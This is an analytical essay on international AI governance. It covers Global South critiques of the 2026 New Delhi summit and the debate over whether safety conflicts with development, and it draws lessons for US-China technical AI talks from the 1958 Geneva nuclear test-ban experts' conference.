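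Africa was less well represented. A copy of the declaration on sharing AI with everyone lists 87 countries. Only 12 are African, fewer than a quarter of the continent's governments, and neither Nigeria nor South Africa is among them. Their absence may only reflect slow paperwork.

The United States and Britain both refused to sign the previous summit's declaration in Paris, according to Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda*. The United States signed the declaration in New Delhi, but its opposition to global rules hadn't softened. Michael Kratsios, a White House technology adviser, said there that "we totally reject global governance of AI" and that focusing policy on safety "inhibits a competitive ecosystem", as Davison reports. The New Delhi declaration evidently contained little that conflicted with this position.

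Safety received more attention at the summit than in the declaration these governments signed. In a track of sessions on coordinating AI safety, ministers and experts discussed how developing economies could shape standards "rather than remain rule-takers", according to NeGD's *Global South Calls for Collective Action to Shape AI Safety and Standards*. Leading AI companies also made two voluntary commitments, to provide insights into how people really use AI and to strengthen testing across languages and cultures.

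### What critics in the Global South found missing

Research ICT Africa, a policy research organization, welcomed the wider participation but called the commitments "minimal and operationally thin". It complained that governments promised in the declaration to democratize AI without explaining how to close the gaps in infrastructure, computing power and capital. Governments had also formed no new coalition, whereas the Paris summit had produced one on AI and the environment with 91 partners.

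The organization says that global safety discussions neglect harms already common in its region, such as AI-enabled targeted hate, discrimination and damage to elections. It wants developers to be accountable for these harms from design through to use. So it thinks Bletchley-style safety is too narrow, but it wouldn't be satisfied with a declaration that leaves out harm altogether.

Rachel Adams, who heads the Global Centre on AI Governance, told Davison that the lack of civil society engagement was a "democratic deficiency". She said, "I don't see why the technology can't slow down," and asked whose view of its speed people were listening to. Her remarks count against the assumption that developing countries simply want more AI sooner.

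The South Centre, an intergovernmental organization of developing countries in Geneva, published a more favorable assessment of the summit in May 2026. Aishwarya Narayanan and a program officer named Danish think the summit showed how to put developing countries' needs at the center of the global agenda. They still want "concrete commitments" to follow, and they regard access as the fundamental issue. They cite estimates that a data center in Africa can cost 10% to 20% more per megawatt than the global average, and that maintenance is often 15% to 25% more expensive in tropical climates than in temperate ones.

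To help with such costs, they support the $3 billion Global Fund for AI that UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for in New Delhi. The fund would be small by the industry's standards, since private investors put that much into American AI roughly every four days in 2025.

The South Centre went further in July, at the first session of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) calls AI "first and foremost a development issue" for the Global South and makes seven demands, some of which differ sharply from what governments had agreed before.

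| | Resolution 78/311 (2024) | New Delhi Declaration (2026) | South Centre statement (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | AI should be "safe, secure and trustworthy" | Recognizes the importance of security | Developing countries should help set safety approaches and tests |
| Human rights | States must respect them | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Technology transfer | "On mutually agreed terms" | Not mentioned | "Should be mandated" |
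| Open-source AI | Has benefits and potential risks | Can help AI spread, "where appropriate" | Should be promoted |
| Money | Encourages more financing | No pledge | Create the Global Fund |

Changing "mutually agreed" to "mandated" turns a request into an obligation. The South Centre doesn't say who would enforce it, and the American and Chinese companies that own the technology are unlikely to share it voluntarily. On open-source AI, the statement mentions local languages and independence from any one supplier but no risks, whereas the 2024 resolution noted that there were some.

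The demand for a say in setting safety approaches and tests is the easiest to defend, because it directly addresses the complaint about tests and others would lose only some control.

### One label for very different countries

Cai and Guan doubt that the Global South will form a single bloc on AI in the near term. They sort its countries by what they can do and what they want:

- Most African Union members put development first.
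- The Southeast Asian countries in ASEAN try to balance the rules of larger powers.
- India, Brazil, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia want to shape rules themselves.
- Pacific and Caribbean island states mostly work within rules and systems that others supply.

Countries in the Global South differ greatly in capability. More than 95% of people in the Emirates and Saudi Arabia use the internet, compared with about 32% in Rwanda. Some countries depend on American cloud services and others on Chinese infrastructure, so a rule that frees one country from dependence may leave another without its cheapest provider. Their interests also differ, since India wants to build an industry that can compete abroad and Fiji wants storm warnings.

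Cai and Guan think a Southern bloc is unlikely and expect looser cooperation on particular issues, such as affordable computing power, open models and data in local languages. That seems right, though their study covers only about 22 of more than 150 economies, and they admit that many of their classifications rest on estimates. They also work at a Chinese institute in Shanghai and describe China's proposals warmly, and cooperation on open models would suit Chinese companies, which supply some of the most popular ones. But if they were trying to flatter a rising Southern bloc, they probably would not have concluded that one is unlikely.

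People within one country also disagree. At the session in New Delhi, Abhishek Singh of the Indian government's AI program said his main goal was to spread AI to more users, though responsibly. Amir Banifatemi of the technology services company Cognizant said that companies don't build safety into their financial planning because "there is no penalty of not being safe", according to Digital Watch's summary. A government that wants to spread AI quickly has little reason to introduce that penalty. Chair, from civil society, was more worried about communities that nobody consults before introducing a tool.

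Thigo and Sibande didn't even agree on what counts as a harm. Thigo complained that Kenyans use a leading chatbot for "the wrong reasons", such as emotional support and companionship. Sibande said soon afterward that she uses one as her therapist, and wondered how anyone would know if she came to depend on it too much. Giving Africans more seats in these discussions would be worthwhile because it would make this disagreement part of them, but it wouldn't resolve the disagreement.

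Calling a policy "development" can close off debate at home, much as calling it "safety" can abroad. Ferguson made this point about development in Lesotho. Suppose a government buys a system that decides who gets food aid, and the system wrongly rejects some widows. If officials describe it as a development project, they can present the rejections as a fault to fix later, or the widows' complaints as an obstacle to progress stirred up by foreigners. The widows can't cite a declaration to support their complaints if it never mentions rights.

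The South Centre's demand that countries treat training data as a "sovereign resource" has a similar weakness. It would help a country bargain with a foreign company that takes its data without paying. But it would strengthen the government's claim to data about its own citizens, and the statement doesn't say what a citizen could do if the government misused that data. The May brief is better on this point because it notes that gig workers and the people who label data for AI systems have no influence over how AI changes their working conditions.

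### Whether safety and innovation really conflict

Wiaterek and Perlo (2025), in *AI Safety and Security Enable Innovation in Global Majority Countries*, call the choice between AI safety and development a "false dichotomy" and argue that it damages the development prospects of emerging economies. They say safety work builds trust, protects institutions and gives a country the skills to run an AI industry. Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan (2025), in *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries*, support the argument with cases from other technologies.

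The 2022 ransomware attack on Costa Rica hit more than 20 government agencies and cost the economy about 2.4% of annual output. This is good evidence that a failure of digital security can set a country back, and that such dangers aren't limited to rich countries. It isn't evidence about AI safety rules, because ordinary computer security might have stopped the attack. Wiaterek and colleagues expect AI to make such attacks more frequent and severe, which is plausible but still a forecast.

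Another case is M-PESA, the Kenyan service that lets people send money by mobile phone. Wiaterek and colleagues say that strong security and institutional backing reassured users, so the service spread and transformed the economy. People do need to trust a service that holds their money, but M-PESA was also very convenient for people without bank accounts, and the article doesn't separate the two causes. Kenya's central bank let the service start in 2007, before the country had specific rules for mobile money, so someone who prefers to regulate later could also cite its success.

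The paper adds that public trust in AI is already high in these countries. This weakens its argument, because if people already trust AI, a government doesn't need safety rules to persuade them to use it. It might instead need the rules to protect people who trust a chatbot more than they should.

Their example of failure is the Bataan nuclear plant in the Philippines, which cost over $2 billion and never operated. They blame inattention to local risks and limited engineering capacity. The case supports addressing safety early, since it is cheaper to assess earthquake risk before building a reactor than afterward. It also shows how expensive safety can be when it is addressed late, because the country paid for a plant that gave it no electricity.

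These cases support the modest claims that technological failures can be very costly for poorer countries and that imported technology has to suit local conditions. Wiaterek and Perlo argue for larger claims without demonstrating them. They suggest that investing in AI safety now could lead to significant growth, "perhaps exponential" in extreme scenarios, but they don't measure the effect. Nor do they show that a ministry with a small budget would do more good by spending it on AI safety than on nurses.

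The reply that this is a false choice works best when a safeguard also makes a product more useful. If testers teach the health chatbot what a Malawian mother means by "throwing away water", it becomes both safer and better at its job. The reply works badly for a rule that keeps powerful open-weight models off the market, because that rule might prevent an attack but would also take a cheap tool away from a hospital.

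Researchers could test the easier half of the claim. A health ministry could introduce a chatbot in some districts after checking it with local mothers, and in others after only the standard English tests. It could compare how many emergencies each version missed and how many women kept using it. If the local checks delayed the launch by six months, the ministry should also count the women who went without advice during the delay. For ethical reasons, nurses would have to monitor both versions, which might save a life but would make the trial more expensive.

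### A network to write the missing tests

The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, launched at the session where Sibande spoke, is trying to do this kind of work. Its founders include Digital Futures Lab in India, a center for responsible AI at IIT Madras, Adams's organization and ITS Rio in Brazil. Urvashi Aneja, who runs Digital Futures Lab, said many developing countries are unlikely to have their own safety institutes soon. Independent organizations that work where people actually use AI can notice problems that a laboratory test would miss.

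Governments in the Global South have little presence in the official bodies. Thigo said that Kenya was the only member from the Global South in the international network of AI safety institutes. That is true only if Singapore is excluded from the Global South, but Cai and Guan include it, another sign of how loosely the label is used. India has had a safety institute since January 2025, according to Okolo, but isn't a member of the network.

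The new network announced five projects for its first year. It would write multilingual benchmarks, classify harms to women so that people can report them consistently, and develop ways to evaluate AI, starting with its effects on jobs. It would also check whether AI tools help clinicians, and write guidance for governments that buy AI. These plans show what the founders think is missing, but not whether they can supply it.

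Other speakers listed the obstacles. Thigo said that researchers in the South lack computing power and people trained to find a model's faults by attacking it. Natasha Crampton of Microsoft asked how anyone could keep up careful, community-led testing across thousands of languages. Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras noted that several AI safety networks were starting at once and might compete instead of coordinating. The companies' promises on usage data and multilingual testing would help, but they are voluntary, and Singh himself asked how to get companies to comply.

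The guidance on buying AI may turn out to be the most useful of the five. Malawi's health ministry can refuse to buy a chatbot that fails a test with Malawian mothers, though Malawi can't tell an American company how to train its models. If ministries in several countries used the same test, a company that wanted their business would have to pass it, even if none of those countries had a say in designing the company's other tests.

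## The case for keeping talks between rivals technical

A defender of technical talks can accept much of what the critics say. Calling a meeting technical affects who attends and what they may raise, and deciding how safe is safe enough requires a value judgment. Even if the weak and middle versions of the claim are both true, a diplomat may still choose the label because the alternatives are worse. If two governments refuse to discuss which of them should lead in AI, they may have to choose between a narrow meeting and no meeting. Choosing the narrow meeting is political because it puts off questions that other people care about, but it may do more good than not meeting at all.

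Supporters of keeping talks technical have to show that broader talks would fail and that narrow ones would achieve something. This defense also doesn't answer the strong version of the claim that framing AI risk as technical is a political choice, because a government can use talks to hide its interests even when the talks are useful.

### What rivals gain from a narrow agenda

Rivals can agree on a fact without agreeing on why it matters. Two towns that both claim a river can share a water-level gauge, even if one fears floods and the other wants to irrigate. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) includes a Cold War example. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorization. Both countries wanted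 fewer accidents, and sharing the designs didn't require either to approve of the other's arsenal.

A government's reasons for talking may also be unfriendly. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes Jeannette Chu, a former American export control official in Beijing, who said that talks give Washington "visibility into where China is going". Without them, she asked, how could Americans understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it"? A Chinese official who reads this has a reason to say less in the talks, but her argument also explains how someone who distrusts Beijing can support talks about safety.

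Talks on a narrow topic also expose fewer secrets. Engineers can compare ways of keeping an AI agent inside a test environment without handing over the agent. At a Brookings Institution event in October 2026, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment said that such exchanges could improve safety practices without immediately requiring binding limits on both sides, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao makes a similar case from Beijing. She prefers small steps, such as joint exercises and agreement on terminology, to a grand bargain, and wants governments to separate the governance of risks from the competition over capabilities. That separation is difficult because a developer can use the results of a test of how well a model attacks computers to improve the model.

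Defenders also hope that technical talks will continue when leaders quarrel. Chinese researchers became the most frequent foreign co-authors of American AI safety researchers in 2017 and still were in 2022, the last year in the data used by Bucknall and colleagues. But professors need less permission than officials do. Kyle Chan of Brookings said at the same event that official talks need a "green light from the top in China", and leaders can later withdraw that approval.

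### Keeping safety from becoming one side's cause

People judge a proposal partly by who supports it. If one party or country makes AI safety its own cause, the other side may oppose it to show loyalty, and evidence then changes fewer minds. Something like this happened to gun control in the United States. In 1977, members who wanted to fight gun laws took over the National Rifle Association, which had concentrated on hunting and marksmanship, and the issue later became a mark of party identity. This is a problem if AI will need years of regulation, because a party that rejects the idea of regulating AI can repeal the rules whenever it wins.

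A technical agenda lets both camps support the same work without adopting each other's language. The American testing center is some evidence for this, since it kept working on cyberattacks and weapons after "safety" was dropped from its name. But the center has reportedly stopped issuing public reports, so a technical agenda gives only limited protection.

A technical label also doesn't guarantee broad support. The climate panel has long avoided recommending policies, yet American parties remain deeply divided over climate change. Avoiding polarization can also mean accepting one party's view of which harms count. If scientists drop research on discrimination because half of a legislature objects to it, they gain that half's support by neglecting the people whom biased systems harm.

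### Which subjects Bucknall and colleagues would choose

Bucknall and colleagues consider four dangers of working with a rival on technical AI safety. Joint research might advance dangerous abilities everywhere, or help the rival catch up. It might reveal other secrets, such as the weak points of a country's digital infrastructure. It might also give a malicious partner a chance to do harm, such as by planting a backdoor in shared software. They assess four areas of research for these dangers.

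| Area | Example | A danger | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification mechanisms | Confirming how much computing power a developer used to train a model | Inspectors learn about secret hardware | Less challenging |
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | A government steers the rules to its own advantage | Less challenging |
| Infrastructure | A shared computing cluster | A partner uses it to build harmful systems | More challenging |
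| Evaluations | Joint tests of hacking ability | Methods that draw out a model's full ability help a rival improve its own | More challenging |

Verification is a relatively safe area for rivals to cooperate on because it can be limited to confirming a claim that a developer has already made. The Open Skies Treaty similarly lets its members fly over one another's territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. Work on protocols is also relatively safe because it mostly involves writing down what both sides already know. Infrastructure is riskier because the same computers can serve many purposes. Evaluations can also be risky because testers may have to share techniques that improve a model's performance, such as telling it to "think step by step", which some developers now build into their products.

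These are judgments about whole areas, and each area has exceptions. A hardware check might require detailed knowledge of a rival's chips, whereas some software for running tests reveals little. Bucknall and colleagues don't advise rivals to avoid the two harder areas. They also didn't investigate the specific benefits of cooperation in each area, so their ranking shows where it is less risky but not where it would do the most good.

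Their criteria are better at identifying the risk of leaks than the risk of political conflict. For example, they suggest that rivals could work together on tests for false or biased content. This would protect secrets, but the US and Chinese governments already want opposite answers to questions about Taiwan. They do warn that protocols could become more politicized than the other areas, but verification can become just as political, as American and Soviet scientists found when they tried to agree on how to detect nuclear tests.

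### Why both sides called the 1958 conference technical

The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated over nuclear weapons from 1946 to 1957 without reaching an agreement. Barth explains in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* that the Americans wanted a working system of controls before any political agreement, while the Soviets wanted to ban the bomb first. A ban on testing looked like a smaller step, but each country would still need a way to know that the other was complying.

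In April 1958, President Eisenhower proposed that scientists work out a monitoring system. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, accepted in May, though he had objected that technical experts couldn't solve a political problem. Critics of technical framing now say something similar about AI. In his letter, Eisenhower had called such studies "the necessary preliminaries to putting political decisions actually into effect". According to Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, the Soviets thought he meant that a treaty would follow and the experts would supply the details, while the Americans meant that the experts would find out whether a treaty was feasible.

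Calling the talks technical probably suited Eisenhower at home too, because his administration was divided over a nuclear test ban. He and Secretary of State John Foster Dulles leaned toward one, while the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission were opposed. Dulles told reporters that the experts would treat detection "as a purely scientific technical matter" and that he expected no need for political guidance.

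The governments chose their delegates with politics in mind. The physicist Ernest Lawrence opposed a test ban, Robert Bacher moderately favored one, and James Fisk led the American group as a neutral chairman. The geophysicist Yevgeny Fedorov led the Soviet delegation, which also included Semyon Tsarapkin, a senior diplomat. The State Department sent only three fairly junior observers. British, French and Canadian scientists joined the Western side, and Czechoslovak, Polish and Romanian scientists joined the Soviet side.

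Scoville writes in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, an account for the CIA's journal, that the Soviets spent the first two days seeking a promise that testing would stop if the conference succeeded. The Western delegates insisted that the agenda was "technical, not political". The Soviets asked for a day's delay, evidently to get instructions, and then gave way. The experts could start work only because both sides had agreed not to discuss whether testing would stop.

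### How the experts agreed on a network

The conference met in Geneva from July 1 to August 21, 1958. The experts agreed fairly easily on how to detect explosions in the air and the ocean. Underground tests were harder, because a seismic station can detect a tremor without identifying its cause. *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC* described the American system of the time as almost certain to detect underground explosions of 10 kilotons or more, but unable to identify them as nuclear. A kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb released about 15 kilotons.

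The experts looked at the first movement of the ground to tell explosions from earthquakes. An explosion pushes outward in every direction, so the ground at every distant station should first move up. In an earthquake, the ground first moves down at some stations. The Western scientists wanted a clear first movement at five stations, so weaker explosions would require a denser network. They had data from only one fully contained underground nuclear explosion, a 1.7-kiloton American test called Rainier.

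The figures below come from Richards and Zavales, and Scoville gives matching ones for the network the experts agreed on.

| Proposal | Control posts | What it would identify |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet opening proposal | 100 to 110 | Underground tests, with help from existing earthquake stations |
| American study | About 650 | 90% of events of 1 kiloton or more |
| Agreed system, August 1958 | 160 to 170 on land, plus about 10 ships | 90% of events of 5 kilotons or more |
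| American estimate for the agreed system, January 1959 | The same | 90% of events of about 20 kilotons or more |

The choice of 5 kilotons did not follow from seismology. Fedorov had indicated that Moscow would not accept a system with 650 posts, and Sir William Penney, the head of the British delegation, proposed a network between the Soviet and American ones in size. Everyone who accepted it also accepted that a government could probably hide underground tests smaller than 5 kilotons. The compromise was sensible, but it was also a value judgment about how much cheating to tolerate, and the scientists made it at a meeting that was supposed to be purely technical.

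Scientific evidence still changed minds. When the Soviets claimed that listening posts could hear explosions from very far away, three Western scientists spent a night analyzing more than 200 observations and showed that the real ranges were much shorter. The Soviets accepted the Western text with minor changes. After weeks of delay, they also agreed that a country's own planes could collect radioactive debris over its territory with foreign observers on board. They accepted 15 to 20 control posts in the Soviet Union, each with at least 30 staff, and agreed in principle to on-site inspection of suspicious events.

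Scoville concluded that the Soviet government had no plans to test secretly during a moratorium. The Western representatives he spoke to had also become less suspicious. The physicist Edward Teller, who opposed a ban, thought the experts had understated the system's limits and ignored deliberate evasion.

The experts didn't settle who would order an inspection. Western delegates wanted every suspicious unidentified event to trigger one. The Soviets wanted a commission to decide each case, with a veto for each member state. With 20 to 100 unidentified events expected each year, the choice of rule could mean dozens of inspections a year or none.

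### How new data reopened the figures

On August 22, Eisenhower said that the experts' agreement "opens up a prospect of progress" and offered to negotiate a treaty. According to *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein 1966), the standard history of the negotiations, talks would start on October 31, and the United States would stop testing for a year from then unless the Soviets resumed. It would extend the pause only if inspections were working and other arms control was progressing. Khrushchev said that the experts had confirmed the Soviet position, and attacked the conditions as loopholes. Both leaders thus accepted the findings but disagreed about what should follow from them.

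In October 1958, just before its testing pause began, the United States set off several underground explosions in the Hardtack II test series. On January 5, 1959, less than five months after the experts had agreed, the American negotiator told Tsarapkin that the new seismic data made detection look much harder. The network was supposed to identify 90% of events above 5 kilotons, but would do so only above about 20 kilotons. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*, Fisk told American officials that the new data were considerably more reliable than the Rainier data. It would have been wrong to withhold them, but the United States had gathered them alone, with its own instruments, and the results supported the government departments that didn't want a ban.

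The Soviets refused to consider the data for months, then sent scientists to a second technical meeting in November and December 1959. Barth used the verbatim record to show how the delegations reached different answers from the same explosions. They disagreed about whether the American seismographs met the 1958 specifications, and about which readings to include in an average. They also drew different lines through the results. For an explosion of Y kilotons, they estimated the seismic magnitude M as:

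- American: M = 3.65 + log Y
- Soviet: M = 4.2 + (2/3) log Y

The Americans expected a 1-kiloton explosion to have a seismic magnitude of 3.65, while the Soviets expected 4.2. Weak earthquakes are far more common than strong ones, so this gap led to very different counts. The Americans estimated that 25,000 earthquakes a year were stronger than a 1-kiloton explosion, and the Soviets arrived at 3,000. The 1958 conference had estimated 10,000.

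Later research gives a magnitude of 3.92 for a 1-kiloton explosion in typical Nevada rock, almost exactly halfway between the American and Soviet estimates. According to formulas reported by Richards and Zavales, the same explosion at the main Soviet test site would have a magnitude of 4.45, which is higher than the Soviets claimed. The comparison is rough because the two sides disagreed about which magnitude scale to use, but it suggests that American scientists were too pessimistic about detecting a secret test where they most feared one.

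In Barth's account, every scientist's position matched his nationality. Hans Bethe supported a test ban and Albert Latter opposed one, yet both defended the American theory that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge cavity. The technical framing thus kept the Americans' disagreement over the ban out of the physics, but it did not keep out the rivalry between the two countries.

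Barth found no evidence in the official record that the Soviet scientists disbelieved their own arguments, and the American scientists had no instructions to stress disagreement. Both sides may have been sincere, since people who fear different mistakes can reach different conclusions from poor data. The American scientists worried most about missing a secret test, while Fedorov was trying to protect an agreement that he thought made a ban possible.

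### What the conference contributed to the 1963 treaty

The conference got the negotiations started by giving Eisenhower the agreed findings on monitoring that he had demanded. His offer led to a pause in testing that lasted until the Soviet Union began a large new series in the fall of 1961. The conference also established that the Soviets would accept some foreign staff and inspections on their territory, which eleven years of broader talks had not done.

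The Limited Test Ban Treaty, signed in Moscow on August 5, 1963, banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground. Jacobson and Stein report that American officials had favored such a ban partly because it would need no control posts or inspections on Soviet soil. Other countries could detect most atmospheric and underwater tests from outside the Soviet Union. The treaty therefore avoided the issue that had divided the scientists since 1959.

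The conference deserves only part of the credit for the treaty. Scientists had helped show which tests a treaty could cover without inspections, but leaders also had to want one. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 pushed both governments to make a serious effort. Radioactive fallout had also reached its highest level that year, and the Kennedy administration was losing interest in further tests because it already had so many weapons.

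The dispute over seismic data also did harm. Richards and Zavales say that a mistaken belief that underground tests could not be monitored well did much to prevent a comprehensive test ban. By the late 1960s, seismologists could monitor tests as well as Washington had wanted in 1963, even without the network planned in Geneva. If governments had built that network, it would have worked about ten times better than required.

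### Where the method breaks

Technical talks run into trouble when the amount of inspection a state must accept depends on a number. In February 1960, the United States proposed inspecting about 30% of unidentified seismic events above magnitude 4.75, which it expected to mean 20 inspections a year in the Soviet Union. That July, the Soviets offered three. In 1962, American scientists found that the Soviet Union had only about 40 shallow earthquakes a year above that magnitude, not the 100 they had extrapolated from records made in 1932 and 1936.

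By a rough calculation, correcting the earthquake estimate from 100 to 40 would have cut foreign inspections from 20 a year to 8. If 20 inspections covered 30% of unidentified events, there were about 67 such events, or two thirds of the old estimate. If two thirds of the corrected estimate also went unidentified, there would be about 27 events, and inspecting 30% of them would take 8 inspections. Any government would have a strong reason to fight over such a count, even if its scientists behaved politely.

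The method also fails when one side revises a number alone. In 1959, the Air Force seismologist Carl Romney told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from 5-kiloton explosions. By the early 1970s, it was clear that the true number was about zero. The Soviets were right to doubt the American revision, but their main objection, that the Americans had used the wrong seismograph, was weak. Data collected jointly would have been much harder to dismiss.

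American, British and Soviet scientists met in May 1960 to plan that kind of research. After a summit between their leaders collapsed the same month, the Soviet government announced that it would do no experiments of its own for the program. The diplomats continued to meet, 68 times by early December, and agreed on a precise definition of magnitude 4.75. This is mixed evidence for the hope that technical talks survive political quarrels, since the meetings outlasted the research that might have resolved the dispute. The scientists had already disagreed about which experiments to run, so the research might have failed anyway.

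The third weakness was that nobody had agreed what a finding would require. Even if everyone accepts that a network will identify 90% of suspicious events, someone who mainly fears more testing will think that is plenty, while someone who mainly fears cheating will worry about the other 10%. Richards and Zavales call the choice between these views "ultimately a political question", but governments handed it to technical experts.

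When the consequences are unsettled, a technical disagreement can also serve as an excuse. The State Department memorandum records an argument that a breakdown over controls would look better to the public than one over the link to disarmament. This shows that officials had thought about how useful a technical dispute might be, though not that anyone altered the data.

AI verification could fail in the same ways. Suppose Washington and Beijing agree on a method for estimating how much computing power a data center has used for training. The method is harmless while they are just comparing instruments. Once an estimate above some limit brings foreign inspectors to a data center in Shenzhen or Texas, each government will want its own engineers to do the estimating. Bucknall and colleagues rate this area as less challenging, but it would then become one of the hardest.

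Negotiators could reduce the danger by deciding beforehand who may revise a figure, what data they must share, and what each result obliges a government to do. These are political decisions, so the leaders would have to take part. Without such an agreement, scientists do better with questions that don't affect any government's obligations, such as how to build a test environment that an agent can't escape. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, similarly said at the Brookings event that arms control was the wrong framework for AI at this stage, partly because negotiators lack the necessary data. He suggested working on standards and guidelines instead.

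### Whether delay favors whoever acts first

Critics reply that while experts avoid the political question, whoever can act decides it in practice. The history of the test ban gives them some strong evidence. In the ten weeks between Eisenhower's offer and the start of negotiations, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all carried out extensive test series. In the three decades after the 1963 treaty, nuclear powers conducted more than 1,500 underground tests, or about one a week. The treaty allowed those tests to continue by leaving them out, though it did not endorse them.

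Countries without nuclear weapons had little say in this. In 1962, Brazil's delegate to the disarmament talks complained that the two great powers were using "universal property", including space and the seas, for tests that served their own interests and harmed everyone else's. Better seismographs would not have resolved his complaint, because he objected to the tests themselves.

But the critics also have to show that putting politics first would have worked better. Governments had tried that for eleven years without success. In April 1959, Eisenhower offered a partial agreement that would ban tests in the ocean and in the atmosphere up to 50 kilometers. Khrushchev refused because the Americans could go on testing underground and in space. Critics raise the same problem, and he was right about underground tests. But four years later he accepted a treaty that still allowed them, and in the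 meantime the nuclear powers had set off bombs with more explosive power in 16 months than in all previous years combined, spreading fallout around the world. Insisting on settling the whole question at once can therefore do as much harm as avoiding it.

The pause in testing was the best response to the critics' worry, because it kept governments from gaining an advantage by prolonging the talks. It wasn't perfect. Khrushchev pointed out that a year was just the time a country needed to prepare its next tests, and France, which had promised nothing, exploded its first bomb in February 1960. But the main rivals weren't testing new weapons while the negotiators argued about detection.

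The 2026 talks between Washington and Beijing have no such pause, so American and Chinese developers can keep building more capable models while officials compare test methods. Five years passed between the Geneva conference and the treaty, but AI developers now release major models every few months. A technical dialogue could still make those models safer, but the critics' objection grows stronger the longer the dialogue runs without a limit on development or a date for discussing one.
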